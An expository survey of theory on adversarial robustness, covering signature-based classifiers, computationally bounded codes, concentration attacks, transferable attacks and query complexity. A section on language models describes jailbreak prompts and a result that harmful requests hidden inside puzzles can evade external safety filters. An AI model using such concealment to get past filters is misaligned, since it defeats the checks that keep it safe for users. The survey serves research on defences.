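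### Proving what a successful attacker would also be able to do

The theorems that Rogaway preferred, which turn an attack on a protocol into a hash collision, need no definition of a secure hash function. One of his examples is a signature scheme that hashes a message and signs the hash. For any forger *A* against this scheme, he writes out two programs that run *A* as a subroutine: *B*, which attacks the underlying signature scheme, and *C*, which looks for hash collisions. He proves that

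Pr[*B* forges a signature] + Pr[*C* finds a collision] ≥ Pr[*A* forges a signature].

*A* succeeds by producing a valid signature on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as a message signed earlier, the two messages are a collision. If it has a new hash, *A* has forged a signature in the underlying scheme. *B* and *C* take little more time than *A*, so anyone who has *A* can also do one of these two hard things. This result is informative even though a program that prints a collision exists.

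The strongest version of the theorem requires only the ability to run *A*, so *A* could be a sealed device or a person with an unexplained talent. Chan and colleagues extend the approach to attackers who use unknown physical resources that nobody can copy or reset, as long as they win repeatedly. Their theorems don't assume that a conventional or quantum computer could imitate the attacker efficiently.

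Such a theorem is easy to prove for the model that misbehaves only on validly signed messages, because anyone who finds a new failing input has forged a signature. An ordinary chatbot was not designed around a hard problem, so finding a universal prompt *u* for it would not obviously solve any other hard problem. Without such a theorem, a developer can report only that nobody is known to have found *u* after a certain amount of effort, and this evidence loses its value as soon as somebody publishes *u*.

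*Attack cost* can still be a useful measure if it counts the work of finding an attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) defines the robustness of a Go program as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats it in a stated share of games, with a cap on the opponent's computation per move. The minimum is taken over a specified set of training methods, which must exclude any method that simply prints the weights of a winning opponent, since that would take almost no computation. Researchers can generally only put an upper limit on this robustness because they cannot try every method. For example, a copy of the program wins half its games against the original, so reaching a 50% win rate takes no more computation than training the program did.

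### Checking a claimed break

A claim of computational robustness is *falsifiable* if someone who has broken it can efficiently demonstrate the break. In Garg and colleagues' game, the challenger only has to draw examples, train a classifier and check the winning conditions. If drawing examples and training are efficient, anyone with a successful attack can prove it by playing the game.

Suppose a developer claims that attackers within some budget win at most 1% of rounds against a finished classifier, but one attack within that budget wins 5%. The attack should win about 50 of 1,000 rounds, and if the developer were right, the probability of at least 50 wins would be below 10⁻¹⁸. Testing a claim about a training algorithm is far too expensive for a large model, because every round needs a new training run. A failed attack is only weak evidence for either kind of claim, since a better attacker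 might have won.

Naor wanted anyone to be able to publish a challenge and check a proposed solution with little computation. This is harder than playing the game, because an assumption with ε = 10⁻⁶ is false if an attack works on slightly more than one instance in a million, and a single random instance would almost never expose such an attack. The publisher can release about 1/ε instances, here a million, and ask for a solution to any one of them. For some problems, including factoring, Naor found a smaller challenge whose size depends on log(1/ε).

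Some assumptions are harder to test. If the attacker chooses questions during the attack, nobody can publish the whole challenge in advance, and the judge may have to run the attacker's program. For some others, the judge cannot tell whether the attacker has succeeded.

All of these cases occur with language models. A developer can publish a list of forbidden requests and invite people to submit prompts that get harmful answers. An attack that adapts to the model's replies needs a judge who hosts the conversation. A claim that nobody can make the model give subtly bad advice is much harder to falsify, because the judge might not recognise the advice as bad.

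Chan and colleagues note that wording a claim more specifically can make it easier to test. Nobody has a systematic way to refute the general claim that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate every physical device. But the claim that no device can factor products of random 1,000-bit primes is easy to test on any particular device by having it try to factor some.

### Codes that correct errors from a bounded attacker

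Error-correcting codes show how much limiting the attacker's computing power can change what is achievable. A sender turns a message of *k* bits into a codeword of *n* bits, a channel flips some of the codeword's bits, and the receiver tries to recover the message. The code's *rate* is *k*/*n*. A failing input here is a pattern of flips that makes the receiver decode the wrong message.

In Claude Shannon's model, each bit flips independently with probability *p*. Reliable communication is possible for any *p* below ½, at rates up to 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H* is the binary entropy function. With *p* = 0.3, a good code carries about 12 message bits per 100 bits sent.

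In Richard Hamming's model, an attacker with unlimited computing power chooses which bits to flip, and the limit on the share of flipped bits falls to ¼. Any 2,001 strings of 1,000 bits include two that differ in fewer than 500 places. If both are codewords, the attacker can turn either one into the same string halfway between them by flipping at most 250 bits, and the receiver then can't tell which codeword the sender used. If 30% of the bits can be flipped, no code with a positive rate works, although a rate of 12% is possible in Shannon's model.

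In *Worst Case Complexity* (2009), Lipton calls Hamming's channel a "genius" and Shannon's "dumb". In 1994 he had proposed a "reasonable" channel between the two, an attacker who chooses the errors but is limited to polynomial-time computation. In his scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret random permutation and a secret random string. The sender shuffles the codeword with the permutation and adds the string, which hides the codeword from the attacker. When the receiver undoes the shuffle, the attacker's errors land in random places, so a code designed for random errors can correct them.

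But this scheme's robustness comes mostly from the shared secret. Micali, Peikert and colleagues, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, point out that the scheme also defeats an attacker with unlimited computing power if the secret is long enough. Limiting the attacker's computing power only allows the secret to be shorter.

They found a scheme that relies on the attacker's limited computing power and needs no shared secret. The sender adds a counter to each message, signs both, and encodes the message, counter and signature together. The receiver computes a short list of all messages that could have led to the damaged codeword and discards those without a valid signature. An attacker can't forge a signature but might make an old signed message appear on the list, so the receiver picks the entry with the highest counter. If one-way functions exist, the scheme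 corrects any share of flipped bits below ½ at a positive rate, though not yet at Shannon's rate.

Micali and colleagues also proved that the limit returns to ¼ if the attacker has unlimited computing power, if the sender has no secret, or if neither side keeps a record such as the counter. Without a secret, for example, the attacker can encode other messages and look for a codeword close to the real one. For 1,000-bit codewords, their proof guarantees that this attack succeeds with probability at least 1/2,001. Asymptotically, a success rate of about 1/(2*n*) counts as a break because it is not negligible, but somebody using a 1,000-bit code might accept that risk.

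In *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, Silbak and Wichs note that limiting the attacker's computation doesn't help a code without randomness, because a small circuit can have the worst message and error pattern built in. They construct some codes that use new randomness for each message, and others that use a public random seed, which the attacker sees before choosing the message and the errors.

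In the simplest seeded version, which only detects errors, each symbol of the codeword contains the seed, a hash of the whole message and one piece of the message. The receiver accepts only if all copies of the seed and hash agree and the hash is correct for the message. Unless the attacker changes every symbol, a wrong message can pass only if it has the same hash as the original. Many such messages exist, but to find one the attacker must find a hash collision.

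For large alphabets, where each symbol can take many values, the codes of Silbak and Wichs with a rate of 0.6 can correct errors in nearly 40% of symbols against an attacker with limited computing power. No code at that rate can correct more than 20% against an unlimited attacker. Silbak and Wichs also proved that any such gain requires cryptography. A code that beats the worst-case limit by using new randomness for each message implies that one-way functions exist, and a seeded code that beats it implies that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

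*Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) presents binary codes with a public seed that can detect nearly any share of errors below ½ at a rate close to 1. It also presents codes that correct shares below ¼, at rates that match the best known codes for the easier task of producing a short list of candidates.

Lipton asked whether a similar theory could cover algorithms in general, with inputs that are neither random nor the worst possible. A reader of his post suggested requiring an algorithm to work on every distribution that is easy to sample from, which is close to what Christiano later asked of AI systems. For certain problems, the reader wrote, a result of Impagliazzo and Levin turns an algorithm that works on one particular distribution into one that works on all the easily sampled ones. But the computation required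 grows exponentially with the length of the programs involved, so the method is useless in practice.

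## When computational hardness protects a model and when it does not

Micali and colleagues protected messages by combining digital signatures with an error-correcting code. Garg and colleagues used the same two tools to build a classifier that fails on some inputs, but those inputs are infeasible to find.

### Signing every input

The construction starts from any classifier *h* that is fairly accurate but easy to fool. In a first version, whoever produces the data signs each input *x* with a secret key and attaches the signature. The new classifier checks the signature with the matching public key. It returns *h*(*x*) if the signature is valid and raises the alarm ⋆ if not. An attacker who changes *x* needs a valid signature for the changed input, and forging one is infeasible.

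This version breaks the usual rules of learning, because a learner is supposed to see only labelled examples and the first version also needs a public key. If the rules allowed extra information, somebody could just hand the learner a robust classifier. Nobody without the secret key could draw new examples, either. Garg and colleagues solve both problems by using new keys for every example:

1. Draw an input *x* and its label *y* from the original task.
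2. Generate a new secret key and public key.
3. Sign *x* with the secret key.
4. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code.
5. Output *x*, the signature and the encoded public key, with the label *y*.

The classifier decodes the key, checks the signature with it, and returns *h*(*x*) or ⋆.

An attacker could look for a second valid signature on the same *x*, but the answer would still be *h*(*x*). They could change *x*, but they would then have to forge a signature on the result under the existing key. Or they could swap in their own public key and sign whatever they like, which takes little computation but requires changing more bits than the code can correct.

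An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature. They find a nearby *x*′ that fools *h*, try every possible signature until one is valid for *x*′, and insert it. Because the signature is short, this requires only a few more changes to the input than fooling *h* alone.

Suppose *h* has error rate α, the encoded key has *n* bits, the code corrects a fraction *e* of errors, and the signature has ℓ bits. Distance is the number of changed bits, or *Hamming distance*. The main theorem (Theorem 8) has two parts:

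- If attackers are limited to polynomial-size circuits and at most *en* changes, the risk is at most α plus a negligible amount.
- If attackers have unlimited computing power and *b* + ℓ changes, the risk is at least the worst-case risk of *h* for *b* changes.

For example, suppose *h* gets 3% of inputs wrong, and 60% of inputs are within 10 bit flips of a failing input. Suppose also that the signature is 500 bits long and the encoded key is 100,000 bits long, with a code that corrects errors in up to 10% of its bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power who can change 510 bits succeeds on at least 60% of inputs, while one with limited computing power succeeds on little more than 3%, even if it can change 10,000 bits. In the theorem, the signature length ℓ grows only like a power of log *n*. Signatures that short require assuming that inverting some one-way function takes exponential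 time, which is a stronger assumption than usual.

With new keys, the scheme works only if there is a limit on how much an attacker can change an input. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an attacker who can submit any input can sign a failing one with a new key, and the classifier will accept it. The first version, with a single fixed key, does not have this weakness, but it needs a trusted source to do the signing. A camera, for instance, could sign every picture it takes. That would prevent later changes to the file, but it would not stop somebody from putting a sticker on a road sign before the picture is taken. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so there is no trusted source to sign them.

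The theorem covers only one classifier, so another classifier for the same task might be worst-case robust. Garg and colleagues therefore apply the construction to tasks from Bubeck, Degwekar and others in which no efficient learner can find a robust classifier. Every efficient learner then produces a classifier that an unlimited attacker can almost always fool, but there is a classifier that resists all efficient attackers.

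### A version without an alarm

Garg and colleagues built a second task in which the classifier always answers 0 or 1, for systems that cannot use the alarm. Each input consists of an encoded message, *n* copies of a string of ℓ bits, and an encoded public key. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random invalid string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

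To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to damage all *n* copies, which takes at least *n* changes and exceeds the budget of *en*. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature, which is just ℓ bits long but infeasible to forge. The computational risk is therefore negligible. An attacker with unlimited computation and ℓ changes succeeds on every input labelled 0, so the worst-case risk is one half. However, this construction is a task of its own and cannot protect an existing classifier.

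### Why a gap requires hard problems

Both constructions assume that signatures are hard to forge. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse: if there is a noticeable gap between computational and worst-case risk, then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average. The theorem assumes that training is efficient and that anyone can efficiently draw examples and check distances.

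The proof turns attacks into logical formulas. For a trained classifier *h* and a test example (*x*, *y*), the formula is true exactly when *x*′ is within the permitted distance of *x* and *h*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, so solving it means finding a failing input. If the worst-case risk is 60% and the computational risk is 8%, about 600 of 1,000 such formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm can solve only about 80.

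A larger formula can require solutions to at least 34% of the 1,000, halfway between the two rates, and it will almost certainly have a solution. Combining many of these larger formulas, with the same kind of hardness amplification that Yao used, makes an efficient solver's chance of success negligible. This gives an efficient way to generate formulas that nearly always have solutions nobody can feasibly find.

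So if efficient algorithms could solve almost all randomly generated NP problems, limiting an attacker's computing power would give no noticeable protection in any task of this kind. The converse does not yield one-way functions, because those require a way to generate a hard problem together with its solution, and the formulas here come without solutions. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap in risk also implies one-way functions.

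Computational hardness protects a model only if most of the inputs an attacker would want to change are hard to attack. Worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee this. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. But this implies only that some combinations of network and input are hard, and an attacker may never encounter one of them.

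### Inputs with independent coordinates

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who also worked on the signature construction, had earlier found a large class of tasks in which hardness cannot help much. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, make these assumptions:

- The *n* coordinates of a natural input are independent, as in a string of random bits.
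- Distance is the number of changed coordinates.
- The classifier already errs on a share μ of natural inputs.
- The attacker can query the classifier, look up true labels and draw new examples.

An attacker can then raise the failure rate from μ to any ρ below 1 by changing, on average, at most

*b* = (2/μ) √(*n* ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. The running time is polynomial in *n*, 1/μ and 1/(1 − ρ). For fixed μ and ρ, the share of coordinates that the attacker changes shrinks like 1/√*n*.

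The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, the attacker estimates the probability of failure if the remaining coordinates were random. If some value would raise this probability by at least a threshold τ of about 1/√*n*, the attacker uses that value. If the original value would lower the probability by at least τ, the attacker replaces it. All other coordinates stay as they are. Each forced increase adds at least τ and a probability cannot exceed 1, so there are only about √*n* changes on average. The unchanged coordinates each move the probability by less than τ, and their effects are unlikely to add up to a large drop. Once every coordinate is fixed, the probability is either 0 or 1, and it is very likely to be 1.

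The formula can be weak at realistic sizes. With a million random bits, an error rate of 1% and a target of 99%, it allows about 460,000 changes, nearly as many as the roughly 500,000 places where two unrelated strings differ. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) reduced the number to a constant times √(*n* ln(1/(εδ))), where ε is the initial error rate and δ is the attacker's chance of failing. Leaving out the constant, that is about 3,000 changes in the same example. No attack can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because it matches what concentration of measure guarantees for attackers with unlimited computing power.

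The new attack also works when the initial error rate is as low as 1/*n*, where the older formula gives more than *n* changes. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, so it is impractical against the password model, where ε is 2⁻¹²⁸. Etesami and colleagues extended the result to Gaussian inputs, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes. They also showed that simpler attacks can take exponential time. An efficient attack of this kind has to adapt its queries to earlier answers and query inputs far from the original, even though the goal is to find a failure nearby.

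These theorems assume independent coordinates, so they do not contradict the signature construction, in which the signature depends on the message. Etesami and colleagues also have a version for dependent coordinates, but there every change affects how the later coordinates are drawn. In the signature task, that would mean the honest signer signs the altered message.

Independence is a more natural assumption for training data, where examples are usually treated as independent draws, however complicated each one is. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could therefore apply the same attack to a training set by treating each example as one coordinate. Suppose a learner trained on 10 million examples gets a particular test input wrong in 10% of training runs. An attacker can raise this to 99% by replacing about 146,000 examples, or 1.5%, with other correctly labelled ones. The attack runs in polynomial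 time but requires a lot of computation, because estimating the effect of each replacement means retraining the model many times.

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that nobody knows whether natural images are concentrated in the required sense. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the error rate that concentration makes unavoidable was far below that of the best robust models at the time. Computational hardness might therefore still protect image classifiers.

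### Random neural networks

Concentration of measure shows that failing inputs are common, but Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that it does not explain why they are so easy to find. A series of theorems about networks with random weights gives a possible explanation. In these theorems, the network's answer is the sign of its output, and an attack succeeds if a small change to the input flips that sign.

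*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that following the gradient flips the answer within a Euclidean distance of ‖*x*‖/√*d*, up to logarithmic factors, where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input and *d* is its number of coordinates. For an image with 150,528 colour values, ‖*x*‖/√*d* is 0.26% of the input's length. An attacker could hardly do better, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of about that size. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step is enough for two-layer networks. Montanari and Wu removed the limits on network width, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covered convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

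| Theorem | Networks with random weights | Limits on size | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth units | Width less than exponential in *d*; for ReLU, also somewhat greater than *d* | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any units | No upper limit on width | One gradient step |
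| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units | Fixed depth, width cannot grow much between layers | One gradient step |

The argument of Bubeck and colleagues is easiest to follow for an input *x* of length √*d*. The network's output and gradient then both typically have magnitude around 1. They proved that the gradient hardly changes when the input moves by much less than √*d*. The network is therefore almost linear near *x*, and a step of constant length along the gradient is enough to push the output past zero. They noted that for ReLU networks, a single fixed direction would work in place of the gradient at almost every input, so an attacker could compute it once and reuse it.

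All four theorems describe untrained networks, which have not learned any task, so flipping their answers is not really a mistake. There is less evidence for trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd from even digits, using images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found a failing input within a few units, a little further than the theorem's scale of 1. Montanari and Wu also cite a theorem on trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers only training sets of up to about √*d* examples, or about 388 for images with 150,528 colour values.

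Training can also make attacks harder. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against one-step attacks resist them to some extent, though multi-step attacks still succeed. Training against multi-step attacks makes networks more robust still. Nobody has a full theoretical explanation for this, and the random-network theorems don't show how far training could improve robustness.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

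Hardness can also help the attacker. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied games between two players with limited computing power, Alice and Bob. There is no perturbation budget, but Alice's inputs have to look natural or Bob will notice them. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- A *watermark*. Alice trains an accurate classifier and gives it to Bob. She can then produce natural-looking inputs that Bob gets wrong too often, whatever he does to the classifier. Someone with Alice's resources who trained a model from scratch would get them mostly right, so Bob's errors reveal that he is using her model.
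- An *adversarial defence*. Bob trains an accurate classifier and shows it to Alice. If she sends inputs that it often gets wrong, he detects the attack.
- A *transferable attack*. Alice can produce natural-looking inputs that every defender with her resources gets wrong too often, however they trained their model.

If learning the task takes a circuit of size *S*, the watermark and the defence work against opponents somewhat smaller than √*S*, and the transferable attack works against defenders of size *S*.

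The proof uses a game where Alice supplies a classifier and some inputs, and Bob has to answer the inputs correctly or flag them. The game has finitely many strategies, so it has an equilibrium. If Bob does well at the equilibrium, he can turn his strategy into a defence by training his own classifier and raising an alarm when the strategy flags the inputs or its answers differ too often from that classifier's. If Alice does well, she has inputs that fool Bob even though he holds her classifier. These inputs are a watermark if someone training from scratch could answer them correctly, and a transferable attack otherwise.

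Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if a defence exists, about *T*² operations are enough to resist an attacker limited to *T* operations. Failing to build a defence with that much computation is evidence for a transferable attack. For an attacker with 10¹² operations, *T*² is 10²⁴, which few defenders could carry out.

They also constructed a task with a transferable attack. Each input is a point on a circle, labelled by which side of a hidden line through the centre it lies on. Half the examples are unencrypted, and in the other half both the point and the label are encrypted. The encryption is *fully homomorphic*, so anyone can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it. Alice learns roughly where the line is, picks a point close to it, encrypts the point and sends it to Bob, who cannot tell that it is unusually hard to classify.

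Suppose Alice can locate the line well enough for an error rate of 1%. A defender limited to the resources in the theorem still errs on at least 0.1% of all points, and these errors lie close to the line. Among the 1% of points from which Alice chooses, the defender errs on about 10%. She sends an ordinary unencrypted point half the time, to match the natural data, so the defender's overall error rate is about 5%. Alice's computing budget grows like 1/ε for an error rate of ε, while the attack works against defenders with budgets on the order of 1/ε². But the main theorem assumes one right answer per question, so it doesn't cover this task, in which an encrypted label has many valid forms.

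Encryption here prevents the defender from recognising a bad input, whereas signatures in Garg and colleagues' construction prevent the attacker from producing an input that the classifier will accept. Głuch and colleagues proved that some such hardness is unavoidable, because any task with a transferable attack gives two sources of data that differ greatly but that no efficient test can tell apart. Cryptographers can normally build pseudorandom generators from such a pair, but the standard method may not work in this case because producing the data requires access to the learning task.

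Simple tasks do not allow transferable attacks. If the VC dimension grows only polynomially with the input length, a defender with polynomial resources can detect attacks even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. Głuch and colleagues note, however, that learning bounds based on VC dimension are often uninformative for large neural networks.

### Images and language

One objection to the signature construction is that the protected task is artificial, because the protection comes from signatures added to the data, and photographs and sentences do not carry any. Garg and colleagues reply that nobody had previously proved that an attacker's limited computing power could help a defence at all. They add that a long input can be altered in exponentially many ways, and that experience in cryptography suggests a large gap between limited and unlimited attackers in such cases. They also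 note that some defences seem to resist known attacks even though nobody can certify them against unlimited attackers, so it might be possible to certify more robustness against limited ones.

The first reply is correct, but it only answers the claim that hardness can never help. The second is weak because a large search space protects a system only if nothing guides the search. A random neural network also has exponentially many possible perturbations, yet a single gradient step finds one that succeeds. A failed signature check doesn't reveal whether a forgery was close, but a neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, which gives an attacker a direction to follow. The third reply is a reasonable plan for research, but a defence that has survived known attacks may still fail against a better attack.

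Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks such as image classification can be more robust against computationally limited attackers than in the worst case. Nobody appears to have settled this. In November 2026, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* still described robustness for modern large-scale systems as far out of reach and the theory of provable guarantees as even further behind.

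For language models, the main theoretical result of 2025 favours attackers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally intractable to filter prompts before they reach a model or answers before they reach the user. As Gluch and colleagues describe the result, there can be harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, a property that transferable attacks also require. For example, an attacker might hide a request inside a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter, which has less computing power, cannot.

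*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* concludes that developers cannot make a model safe by leaving all judgment to external filters. This conclusion follows for filters that must work on every possible model. The result does not show that every existing chatbot will solve a puzzle that hides a request and then comply, since the model can still refuse after reading the request.

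## Counting the queries an attacker needs

A company that keeps its model's weights private can limit how many queries an attacker makes. Theorems about this limit hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so they don't need to assume that any computational problem is hard.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of one scale, measured in queries. An attacker starts with no knowledge of the particular classifier and, after querying every input, knows its whole input-output function. With unlimited computing power, the attacker can then find every failing input, so reading the code would reveal no further failures.

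### Half the damage of a fully informed attacker

The definition covers tasks with two labels. The attacker can ask up to *q* questions of the form "does the classifier label this input 1?" and can base each question on earlier answers. The attacker must then commit to a perturbation strategy, a rule that moves every possible input by at most the perturbation budget. The damage is the share of natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the rule has moved them.

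An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier can cause an error rate equal to the classifier's worst-case adversarial risk. The *query complexity* of attacks on a learning algorithm is the smallest number of queries *q* with which some attacker can cause at least half that error rate in 99% of training runs. For example, if 60% of images have a failing input within the budget, the attacker has to make the classifier err on at least 30% of images.

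This attacker knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not which training examples the learner received or what random choices it made. All of the protection comes from this ignorance. If the algorithm makes no random choices, an attacker who steals the training set can repeat the training and needs no queries.

Głuch and Urbanke based the attacker's commitment to a rule on real experiments, in which attackers query a model, train a copy on its answers and then work only with the copy. They mention other reasonable definitions, such as the number of queries needed to attack one given input.

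A classifier with high query complexity can still suffer serious damage, because the target is half of the possible damage. In the example, an attacker with too few queries to reach the target might still make the classifier err on 29% of images. A classifier with no failing inputs has a query complexity of zero, because half of the possible damage is zero. Query complexity is therefore hard to interpret without the adversarial risk.

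### The entropy theorem

Training can produce many different classifiers, depending on the examples and the random choices. Suppose that no single perturbation strategy does half the possible damage to more than a fraction π of them. Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker who succeeds with probability 1 − κ then needs at least

*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/π)

queries. The bound follows from counting. There are at most 2^*q* possible sequences of *q* yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^*q* different strategies. Each works on at most a fraction π of the classifiers, so together they work on at most 2^*q* π, and this has to be at least 1 − κ. If no strategy works on more than one classifier in a million, a 99% chance of success takes at least 20 queries.

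The original proof uses entropy, which measures how many yes-or-no questions it takes on average to identify a random outcome. The more a classifier's decision boundary varies from one training run to the next, the more questions an attacker needs to locate it. The guaranteed minimum number of queries falls when each answer can carry more information. A reply that names one of 1,000 classes can carry about 10 bits, so the minimum is only a tenth of what it would be with yes-or-no answers. With a 32-bit numerical score, it is a thirty-second.

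### Accuracy and the 38-query guarantee

The entropy theorem has a corollary for accurate classifiers. It assumes the following:

- In at least 99% of training runs, the error rate is at most δ.
- In at least 99% of training runs, the adversarial risk is at least η.
- For every point within the perturbation budget of the data, at most a fraction *C*δ of training runs produce a classifier that gets this point wrong.

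The query complexity is then at least log₂(η/(3*C*δ)). Any fixed strategy moves each input to one particular point, and at most a fraction *C*δ of training runs get that point wrong, so the strategy's average damage is at most about *C*δ. It can therefore reach a damage of η/2 in at most about 2*C*δ/η of the runs. Applying the entropy theorem to this fraction gives the bound, with a 3 in place of the 2 to cover the small corrections.

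Suppose the adversarial risk η is 1/2, the error rate δ is 2⁻⁴⁰ and *C* is 1. Then η/(3*C*δ) is 2⁴⁰/6, whose base-2 logarithm is about 37.4, so the attacker needs at least 38 queries.

For a classifier that makes about one error in a trillion, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker needs roughly 40 queries. Halving the error rate adds one query to this bound. At an error rate of 1% the bound is 5 queries, and raising it to 1,000 would require an error rate of about 10⁻³⁰². A real attack may take many more queries than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

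Głuch and Urbanke present the corollary as an answer to earlier work that found a conflict between accuracy and robustness, since here greater accuracy brings more protection. This depends on the third assumption, that the classifier's errors fall in different places from one training run to the next. If the same sticker on a road sign fools the classifier after every training run, *C*δ has to be 1, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees no protection.

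### Nearest neighbours, straight lines and spheres

A *nearest-neighbour* classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke analysed it on a simple task where the two classes are parallel line segments a distance *z* apart. Each segment is *m* units long and has about one training example per unit of length. The attacker can move an input by *z*/10.

The classifier's weak spots are gaps between neighbouring examples. If a gap on one segment is longer than about 1.8*z*, an attacker can push an input from the middle of the gap slightly towards the other segment, where the closest example is likely to have the wrong label. The gaps occur independently along the segments, so an attacker who queries one place learns nothing about places far away. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore grows at least in proportion to *m*, and so to the size of the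 training set.

This theorem applies to an attacker who wants nearly all of the possible damage, not half of it. An attacker who makes no queries can still do part of the damage by moving every input straight towards the other segment.

On the same task, a learner could instead fit a straight line between the two segments. An attacker can find a point on this line by repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer changes. Ten questions narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. Two such points determine the line, so about 20 questions are enough however large the training set is. Głuch and Urbanke argue this informally, without a proof.

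The comparison doesn't mean that nearest neighbours are safer. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, has no failing inputs within *z*/10 once the training set is large enough, so its query complexity is zero.

Their third case is the network with an ellipsoidal boundary that Gilmer and colleagues trained to separate two concentric spheres. If its error rate is 10⁻²⁰, *C* is 1, and half of all points have a failing input within the budget, then the accuracy corollary guarantees that the attacker needs at least 64 queries. Even for an error rate as high as 1%, Głuch and Urbanke expect the attacker to need on the order of *d* queries, where *d* is the number of dimensions, because the task looks the same from every direction and the attacker cannot know in advance which way the ellipsoid points.

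They proved this only for a simplified version in which all the errors lie in one cap around a random direction. In that version, an attacker needs on the order of *d* queries to cause nearly all of the damage, and on the order of *d* queries are enough to cause half of it. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They also expect about *d*² queries to be enough, because an ellipsoid has on the order of *d*² adjustable numbers. In 500 dimensions, the range is 500 to 250,000 queries, ignoring constants.

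### Adding randomness to a finished classifier

A developer can also add unpredictability after training. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, start from any accurate classifier and do the following:

1. Divide the space of inputs at random into cells, each no wider than the distance between the two classes.
2. For a new input, look at the natural data that fall in the same cell.
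3. Return the answer that the original classifier gives to most of these data.

No cell contains natural inputs from both classes, so the majority answer is wrong only in cells where the original classifier errs on at least half of the data. The error rate can therefore at most double. To change an answer, an attacker has to move an input into another cell without knowing where the cell boundaries are.

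Randomized smoothing gives no such assurance about accuracy. Głuch and Urbanke describe a task in which the data lie in two separate discs. The original classifier labels both discs correctly but gives the empty space around them the right-hand disc's label. With enough noise, most noisy copies of any point land outside the left-hand disc, so the smoothed classifier gives every point the right-hand label and is wrong half the time.

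In the language of queries, the cell method guarantees a query complexity on the order of

ε/(√*d* · ε′),

where ε is the distance between the classes, ε′ is the perturbation budget and *d* is the number of coordinates. For an image of 150,528 numbers, √*d* is about 388. If the classes are 1,000 times as far apart as the attacker can move an image, the formula gives 2.6 queries, leaving out the unknown constant.

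The guarantee can never be much larger for images of this size. With colour values from 0 to 1, two images can be at most 388 apart, which is the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. So ε/√*d* is at most 1 and the formula gives at most 1/ε′, which is two queries for a budget of 0.5. For a budget of 1.52, enough to change every colour value by one step, the guarantee is less than one query.

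The protection is weak because cells in high dimensions have walls close to almost every point. A cube with a diagonal of 1 has sides of 1/√*d*, or 1/388 here. Cells this small would also rarely contain a second natural image whose label could count in the vote. Some bounds in the 2019 paper depend on the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and for photographs that dimension may be much lower than the number of colour values. Głuch and Urbanke wrote that a general defence would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness if it forced attackers to make a number of queries exponential in *d*, but the cell method is very far from doing so.

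### Attackers who never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines success differently. The attacker receives a list of inputs and can query a classifier from a known class. A *perfect* attacker finds a successful perturbation for every input on the list that has one, whichever classifier in the class it faces. An attacker is *efficient* if the number of queries it makes grows in proportion to the length of the list. Głuch and Urbanke, by contrast, allow their attacker to fail on half of the vulnerable inputs and on 1% of training runs.

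Ashtiani and colleagues also consider an outside auditor who wants to measure a classifier's adversarial risk without seeing its code. This is easy if every input has a finite *witness set*, a set of points whose labels determine whether any allowed perturbation changes the answer. Suppose the classifier divides the plane with a straight line and the allowed perturbations form a diamond around the input. Any line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the others, so the input and the four corners form a witness set.

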